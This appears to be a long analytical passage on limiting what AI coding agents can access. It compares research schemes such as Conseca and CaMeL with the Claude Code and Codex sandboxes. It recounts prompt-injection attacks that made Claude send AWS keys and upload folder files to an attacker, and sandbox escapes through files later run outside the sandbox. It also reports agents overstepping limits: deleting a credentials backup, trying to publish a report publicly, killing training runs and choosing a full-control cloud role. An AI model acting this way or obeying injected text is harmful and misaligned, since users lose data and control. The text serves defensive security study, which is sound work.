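A request such as "fix the failing build" doesn't specify which files the agent will need, and the right access changes from task to task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a programming agent connected to GitHub. One common kind of access token gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, for use in every project its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one project, the agent needs two read-only tools. Its next task may be to repair that project's code, which requires write access.

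The simplest answer is to give the agent access to the project directory. This protects Maria's photographs and her private key, but not the files inside the directory. An agent can damage those even without an attacker. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a user asking for a tidy-up of a directory with five files, two of them rubbish. Three of the four agents tested also destroyed `.env.old`, a backup of login credentials. Vague requests make such damage more likely. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent-model combinations on requests that left out details. The agents mostly guessed what the user wanted, and between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary.

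A directory grant can also give an agent more authority than permission. Commey notes that in most of one series of seven escapes, the agent never broke the sandbox but left a file in the project that a tool outside the sandbox, such as an editor, later ran. The infected spreadsheet that Polaris copied back to its user's documents did harm in the same way.

Another answer is to ask the user when the agent needs something new. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its programming agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless, but these are the conditions in which Yee expected people to stop reading. A file dialog would be better than a yes-or-no prompt, because Maria would have to pick the file herself. But she would have to be present and know which file the build needs,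 and she may have given the agent the job because she doesn't know that.

Parkinson and colleagues propose using temporary grants to reduce the number of questions. The owner sets an outer limit in advance, and the agent can obtain extra access within it that later expires. Each grant uses up part of a budget, and it uses more as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. One such combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. The amount used is multiplied by 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction of the combination that the session already has. The multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses the third outright. A property still counts after its grant expires, because the model has already read the text. Nobody has tested the scheme, and Parkinson and colleagues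 concede that an agent has no inherent reason to save its budget.

### Deriving the limits from the request

A system can also work out the agent's limits from the user's request before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues give the example of a request to send Bob $100, which should authorize only that transfer.

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, built a version for Linux commands, called Conseca:

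1. A language model receives Maria's request, descriptions of the available commands, and facts the developer has decided to trust. In the prototype these include the names of files and directories, but not their contents.
2. The model writes a policy that allows or forbids each command, restricts its arguments and gives a reason. For a tidying task, for example, it might let `rm` delete only files in `/tmp`.
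3. The agent proposes a command. Ordinary code, with no model involved, compares it with the policy and either runs it or returns the reason for refusing.

Whoever wrote the report can't change this policy, because the model that writes the policy is never given the report. File names are a weaker point, since a stranger can choose the name of an attachment.

Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 tasks involving files and email, and ran each five times. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email with instructions to forward messages about urgent security problems. With no policy, the agent forwarded them even when its task was only to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one to carry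 out the requests in urgent emails.

The test was small and used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model now far out of date, but the causes of failure are instructive. Conseca sometimes blocked a step that the task did not strictly require, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it, and the agent got stuck. Conseca also can't predict what a task like "do what my manager's email asks" will need. It checks the text of the agent's commands, not what programs do once they are running, so a tampered `cat` could still read the key. Limiting programs as well would require turning the policy into grants that the operating system enforces.

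CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, fixes the agent's actions as well as its permissions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its design. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. In simplified form, the plan for Maria's request would be:

    text = read_file("report.txt")
    summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this", text)
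    write_file("summary.txt", summary)

An interpreter runs the plan. A second, quarantined model reads the report and returns a summary, but it has no tools and can't issue instructions to the first model. The injected line about the private key can therefore affect only the wording of the summary. The interpreter also labels every value with its sources and with who may read it, and checks those labels before each action. If a plan sends an email to an address found in the report, for example, the label shows that the address came from the report, and the interpreter can refuse to send the email.

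The plan is harder to write when one file leads to the next. A plan for repairing the build could include "open the file that the compiler's error message names", but an attacker may have influenced that message. The attacker can then choose the file if the interpreter accepts the name, and the agent can't repair the build if the interpreter refuses it.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection, with comparable success at ordinary tasks. A later measurement found a much higher cost. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, took AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks and generated 3,551 possible actions, some necessary and most not. They presented these directly to several defences to see which they would allow. The results below are for defences that relied on the model Sonnet-5:

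| Defence | How it decides | Unneeded access allowed, weighted by harm | Needed actions allowed | Attacks it would allow, of 609 | Tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Plan written from the request | 9.0% | 70.0% | 16 | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| AC4A | Rules written once from the request | 11.1% | 71.5% | 46 | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Progent | Rules written from the request, then updated | 10.3% | 90.2% | 34 | 87.6%, 87.6% |
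| Permission Assistant | A model judges each action | 8.1% | 96.1% | 25 | 85.6%, 74.2% |

For comparison, a list of exactly the tools each task needed, with no limits on their arguments, allowed 35.5% of the unneeded access. The four defences differ too little in that column to rank them reliably, but they differ greatly in completed tasks.

In one of the tasks, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent from 1,100 to 1,200, so the correct amount appears only in a document the user didn't write. CaMeL refused the correct payment, while Progent allowed it but also allowed payments of 0 and 0.01. Permission Assistant allowed the correct amount and refused the wrong ones.

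*Progent* (2025) uses a model to write the rules for a task and revise them as results arrive. When Sharma and colleagues turned off the revisions, the system allowed 56% more unneeded access and almost the same needed actions. Revision seems to be the best of these approaches when a task's needs can't all be named in advance. However, results from strangers may influence the rules, which CaMeL and Conseca prevent by design. AgentDojo's tools do narrow jobs such as sending money or listing appointments, so these numbers may overstate how well a defence would handle arbitrary shell commands.

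Several successors to CaMeL appeared in 2026. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to groups of agents. *ChainCaps* attaches authority to data and only lets that authority shrink as the data moves from tool to tool, so that a series of individually harmless steps can't together leak the data.

*CapLite* (2026) comes closest to Plash's rule. Before an agent changes anything, ordinary code checks that each sensitive argument, such as a recipient, appears exactly in the user's request. If it doesn't, the user has to confirm it. Applied to Maria's files, this rule would let the agent write to `summary.txt` but not to `.bashrc`. An audit of 25,452 runs found no violation of the rule. But if Maria describes a recipient without naming them, she has to confirm the recipient, and CapLite's evaluation counted such cases as failures.

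### Whether a model can write the read and write marks

The main objection to Plash's shell, that people found its arrows and plus signs tedious, is much weaker when a language model writes the command. A model could generate `gcc -c foo.c => -o foo.o + .` or the longer options of `pola-run` equally well, and it can often infer that a compiler needs header files. If it leaves out a grant, it can read the error and try again.

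An agent can safely write these marks for the programs it runs, because it cannot grant them more access than its own limit allows. It should not write that limit after reading the report, because the report could then influence it. A separate model that has seen only the request could write the limit instead, as in Conseca.

Either way, the grants have to be accurate. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tested whether models can write accurate grants for 120 realistic terminal tasks. Each model received a task and a description of the machine, and had to list the files that the job needed to read, write or execute. Leading models often left out files that the job required and, in the same policy, granted sensitive files that it didn't. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake, either granting too much or too little.

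Splitting the work into two steps helped. The model first simulated the task and listed everything it might need, then checked whether the task justified each entry. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and made attacks less successful for every model tested.

Models make similar mistakes in other kinds of access rules. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model writing rules directly left out the ownership condition in 60% of the rules that needed one. The rules were valid code, so nothing drew attention to the omission.

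An agent that learns from its errors may come to make broad grants, as a person would with `+ => .`, because an extra grant causes no error. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 situations where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of the situations.

Training can reduce a model's use of unneeded access. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and penalized it for using more access than a task needed. In the best of three training runs, the share of runs with excess access on 500 new tasks fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. On an outside test whose instructions did not mention privilege, the trained model did no better than the original. Tu and Tu recommend using such training alongside sandboxes, not instead of them.

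Running the command checks a grant more directly than asking a model's opinion. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes one permission at a time, repeats the task in a restricted sandbox and tests the result. If the result still passes, the task didn't need that permission. The paper uses this method to find suspicious instructions in project files, but it would also suit a command like `gcc`, which runs many times with nearly the same needs. It suits a one-off task less well, because the task must be repeated for every permission.

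A task also doesn't always have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. For roughly 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft's service, and 3.2% on Google's, two or more sets were each sufficient, none contained another, and they authorized different operations. Someone still has to decide which set exposes less of what matters to Maria.

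## How today's AI agents limit what their shell commands can reach

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write shell commands and run them on the user's computer. Both can confine those commands to a sandbox. Plash worked out each command's access from the files it named, but these agents set one boundary, usually around a project directory, and apply it to every command in the session.

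Suppose that Maria starts an agent in `~/project` and asks it to compile her program. The agent writes `gcc -c foo.c -o foo.o`, which a Plash user had to type as `gcc -c foo.c => -o foo.o + .`

### Default access to files

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, a sandboxed command can then write to Maria's working directory, a temporary directory and any directories she has added. It can read almost everything on the computer, including her private key. Anthropic supplies no list of credential files to block, so she has to list them herself.

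Codex's sandbox is on by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says the default settings block network access and allow writing only in the workspace, meaning the current directory and temporary directories such as `/tmp`. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a Chinese-language page from September 2026, describes the same boundary. OpenAI sets no general limit on reading in this mode.

Both products use the operating system's own confinement, through Seatbelt on the Mac and through bubblewrap, which works from an ordinary account, on Linux. They therefore need no modified C library. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the tools that Codex runs inherit its limits. `make` and every compiler it starts therefore have the same access, as they did under Plash.

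If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, it runs commands without one by default, and on native Windows it always runs them without one. Codex on a Mac refuses to run a command when it can't enforce the chosen limits. This behavior is closer to that of Plash, where a program that lost its file server couldn't open any more files.

The two systems also protect some files inside the project, because other programs may later run those files outside the sandbox. Claude Code blocks changes to its own settings, to shell startup files and to the hooks in `.git`, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. Codex makes all of `.git` read-only. This also keeps a command from destroying the project's history, but it can block routine work, because Git has to write to `.git` to record a new version.

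### One compiler, four arrangements

If someone has tampered with `gcc`, the damage it can do depends on where it runs:

| What the tampered `gcc` tries | Plash | Claude Code, sandbox off | Claude Code, sandbox on | Codex, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading `foo.c` and the project's headers | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Reading Maria's private key | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
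| Overwriting `foo.c` | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Deleting the rest of the source code | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Adding a command to `~/.bashrc` | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Sending what it has read to another machine | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds only for approved hosts | Fails |

Both current tools let a command reach far more than the files it names. The compiler needs to read some source files and write one output file, but it can read most of the disk and change any file in the project. Plash restricted file access much more tightly but did not control network access.

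Blocking the network doesn't entirely make up for the compiler's broad read access. The compiler has no permission to use the network, but it still has some authority over what leaves the machine. It could print the private key in an error message, which the agent would read and send to the company that runs the model. It could also hide the key in a source file that Maria later publishes.

A fixed boundary avoids one of Plash's worst faults, its vulnerability to planted symbolic links. In the newer sandboxes, the writable area doesn't depend on the names in the command, so a malicious compiler gains no extra access by replacing `foo.o` with a link to `~/.bashrc`.

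Users can narrow the defaults. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an older version of its documentation, includes settings that hide the home directory from commands and make the project readable again:

    "denyRead": ["~/"],
    "allowRead": ["."]

Codex has a more flexible system of named profiles, which OpenAI's *Permissions* still described as a beta feature in July 2026. This profile, adapted from OpenAI's examples, comes close to Plash's grants for `gcc`:

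    default_permissions = "compile"

    [permissions.compile.filesystem]
    ":minimal" = "read"
    ":slash_tmp" = "write"

    [permissions.compile.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
    "." = "read"
    "out" = "write"

The entry `:minimal` covers the system files that common tools need, much like Plash's default grants. Commands can read the whole project but write only to its `out` directory and to `/tmp`, where `gcc` keeps temporary files. A profile sets the limits for a session, whereas Plash's shell set new limits with every command line. If the agent next has to correct a mistake in `foo.c`, Maria has to choose a wider profile.

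### Access for a single command

Claude Code has a form of grant that lasts for one command, but it covers network access. A sandboxed command can't connect to other machines directly. It has to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the requested host's name against a list. The list starts empty, and if Maria approves a host when Claude Code prompts her, that host normally stays approved for the rest of the session.

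In auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews actions in Maria's place, and the agent has to list the hosts that each command needs. To install a JavaScript package, for example, it might list `registry.npmjs.org`. Anthropic says that if the classifier approves, only that command can reach the host, and only while it runs. This resembles Plash's rule, except that the agent, not the user, names what the command can reach.

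Codex can do something similar for files. *Agent IDE* (Hurd, 2026), a modified copy of Codex's source code, describes a feature that lets the model request extra permissions for one command, such as writing to a particular folder. The command then runs in the sandbox with those permissions added. They only add to what the session already allows, so `gcc` could still delete the rest of the project.

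### How users widen access

Maria can widen the boundary a little or remove it altogether:

| What Maria does | What later commands gain |
|---|---|
| Adds another directory | Every command can write there |
| Approves a host for the session | Every sandboxed command can reach it |
| Exempts a command from the sandbox | That command runs with all of her access |
| Turns off the sandbox and the prompts | Every command runs with all of her access |

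A configuration that OpenAI published from its own use of Codex makes all of `~/development` writable, so an agent working on one project there can change all the others.

Exempting a command from the sandbox is riskier than it appears, because the rule matches the command's text and doesn't limit the files the command uses. Anthropic cites `docker compose`, which starts programs according to a configuration file in the project. If Maria exempts it, the agent can rewrite that file and then run `docker compose` outside the sandbox to start whatever programs the agent chose.

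When the sandbox makes a command fail, Claude Code may also retry it outside the sandbox. This has the same effect as the two exclamation marks that switched off Plash's restrictions, except that the model makes the request. In manual mode, Maria normally has to approve the retry. But if she has written a rule that lets `curl`, a download program, run without a prompt, that rule also lets the retry run outside the sandbox without her approval. She can turn these retries off.

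Codex once had an approval setting, `untrusted`, that prompted the user before any command that could change something. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has retired it. The replacement prompts only when the agent tries to leave the sandbox, so Maria would no longer see a prompt before a command that deletes `foo.c`. Vaughan advises people who relied on `untrusted` to write rules for particular commands, such as `git commit`.

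### How often people approve prompts

Yee and Seaborn predicted that people would stop reading confirmation boxes, and Anthropic has since published figures that bear on this. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, puts the share at 97%.

Perhaps few of the prompts asking users to approve an agent's action deserve a refusal. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a typical sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user for approval. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of those and refused 7, about one in a hundred.

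To test whether people pay attention to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

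Yee and Seaborn expected the decline over a session. But about 83% of people approved the dangerous command even near the start, so habit formed during the session can't be the main explanation for the approvals. Some people may have already had the habit from earlier work. Others may not have cared, since they were testing in an environment set up for the study and had none of their own files to lose, so the rate may be different on people's own machines. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts, although that gives no obvious reason to doubt the count.

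Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, but the gap fits Yee's point that users lack the context to judge security questions. Maria can more easily tell whether a plan would build the program she wants than judge a long shell command.

A sandbox reduces permission prompts because the user doesn't have to approve actions that stay inside it. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut these prompts by 84%. If people become less careful as prompts accumulate, they should pay more attention to the ones that remain, though Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

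Many people have found other ways to stop the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands automatically. It says 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed a whole programming language, for example with a rule for anything that starts with `python`. Allowing a whole language is hardly narrower than allowing every command, since a Python program can do nearly anything its user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

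Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among a sizable minority of people at OpenAI. Plash's `+ => .` offered a similar shortcut.

Sandboxes also take work. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because the user has to configure each new capability. People could have made the same complaint about Plash, and it may help explain why the sandbox in Claude Code is still optional.

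### Replacing the user with a second model

Both companies now let users have a model answer the prompts. Claude Code starts in this mode, called auto mode, by default in a terminal, according to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026. The classifier that answers the prompts receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions, but not the contents of files or web pages, so text injected into a report can't reach it directly. Conseca takes the same precaution with the model that writes its policies. Claude Code allows most reads, and edits inside the project, without review.

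In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused 6 that auto mode would have allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110 commands, about one in ten.

Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode, and those who wanted to approve each action may have been doing riskier work.

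For prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned a test from the company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attacks ten times each in July 2026:

| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| The latest Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

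Even without auto mode, the Claude models resisted nearly every attack, so this test is a poor measure of how much auto mode adds. Automatic review made a larger difference in Codex, cutting successful attacks by about two thirds. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer refused 99.3% of the prompt injections in their own synthetic tests, but they caution that people had found ways to mislead it and that it offers no guarantee.

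Like Conseca, a reviewer that sees only the command can't detect a tampered `gcc`. Anthropic notes that a sandbox still works "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". But Claude Code's default setup has the reviewer on and the sandbox off, so nothing limits the tampered compiler once it starts, which is the case Plash was designed for.

Research systems differ in the same way. Progent checks the arguments the agent supplies to each tool, while AgentBouncer checks each file request as a program makes it, so only AgentBouncer could detect a compiler opening a private key. Plash's shell set the program's file access before the program started, without needing a model.

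### Would grants for each command have prevented the known incidents?

Develeap's *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a consultancy's blog post, retells the case of a user who approved a cleanup command from Claude Code. The command included `~/`, the home directory, and wiped it. Suppose that the agent had written this:

    rm -rf old-tests ~/

Plash would have refused that exact line, because a name without an arrow is read-only. But an agent that knew Plash would have written `rm -rf => old-tests ~/`, and the shell would have granted write access to both directories. The mistake was naming the wrong directory, and a system that treats naming a file as permission to use it can't correct that. There is little reason to think a user who had overlooked `~/` would have noticed the arrow.

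If the user had started Claude Code in a project directory with the sandbox on, most of the files would have survived, because `rm` could not have deleted anything elsewhere in the home directory. Anthropic has since made Claude Code detect deletions aimed at the home directory, and by default no mode approves them automatically.

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an attacker could get in through an employee by emailing a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read `~/.aws/credentials`, which holds the keys to a cloud computing account, and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

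A Plash-like shell would have granted access to the credentials file as soon as the agent named it in a command. Limits derived from the user's request, as in CaMeL and Conseca, would probably also have failed, because the request contained the instruction. A fixed rule that kept the agent out of `~/.aws` would have worked. Claude Code's sandbox with its default settings would also have worked, as long as nobody approved the outside address, because the agent could have read the keys but not sent them.

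Another attack affected Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. This one contains only the folder the user selected and a folder of Claude's settings. The user picks her folder much as she would in a powerbox, and can make it read-only or forbid deletion.

In the attack, a file in the selected folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork needs to work.

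Anthropic concluded that putting a host on the permitted list is better thought of as "a capability grant". Strictly, the entry was less than a capability, because it identified only a service. The right to use a particular account came from a key that the attacker supplied, much as on Unix a file name identifies a file but the right to open it depends on the user number. Cowork now ties the service to the account by passing on only requests that carry the token it issued for that session.

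Narrower grants to the agent would have reduced the loss here. If the user had selected two files instead of a folder, the attacker could have taken only those two. Grants for each command would not have helped, because the agent could have named the other files one by one.

Anthropic also received reports of attacks that needed no command from the agent. If a programmer downloaded a stranger's project and opened it in Claude Code, the stranger's code could run immediately, because Claude Code read the project's settings and ran any commands in them before it displayed the prompt about whether to trust the folder. Claude Code now reads those settings only after the user answers the prompt.

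Grants for each command are meant to protect against a program that misuses its access after the agent has picked the right file. None of these four cases involved such a program. Four cases are too few to show how common these attacks are, and a tampered compiler that secretly copied a key might never be noticed. Still, the cases suggest that limiting the agent should come before adding grants for each command.

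### Granted files and online accounts

Neither kind of limit protects a file that the job requires. An agent that has to edit `foo.c` can fill it with mistakes, and one that has to update a spreadsheet can erase the figures. Forbidding deletion, an option in Cowork, doesn't stop the agent from replacing a file's contents. The remedy is an older copy that the agent can't change. OpenAI partly follows this logic in Codex, which suggests write access in a folder under version control and read-only access elsewhere. But version control restores only what somebody has already recorded, so unrecorded work can still be lost.

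Online accounts are harder to protect, because the damage happens on other machines. Anthropic describes three actions by Claude that auto mode blocked inside the company:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, it tried to stop processes across about two thousand containers and queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of processors.
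- Asked to set up read-only access to billing information, it chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

The agent may well have needed every local file it used in these cases. A command that manages a cloud account has to read the file that holds the account's password or key, so a system of file grants should allow it. That one file gives the command the authority to delete everything in the account.

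Claude Code can let sandboxed commands use a credential without revealing it to them. If Maria turns on masking for a GitHub token, the commands receive only a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real token in requests to the hosts she allows. A tampered program then can't steal the token and use it elsewhere. It can still send GitHub a request to delete her project, and the proxy will add the real token to that request. To prevent this, she needs a token that doesn't allow deletion, and only GitHub can issue such a token and enforce its limits.
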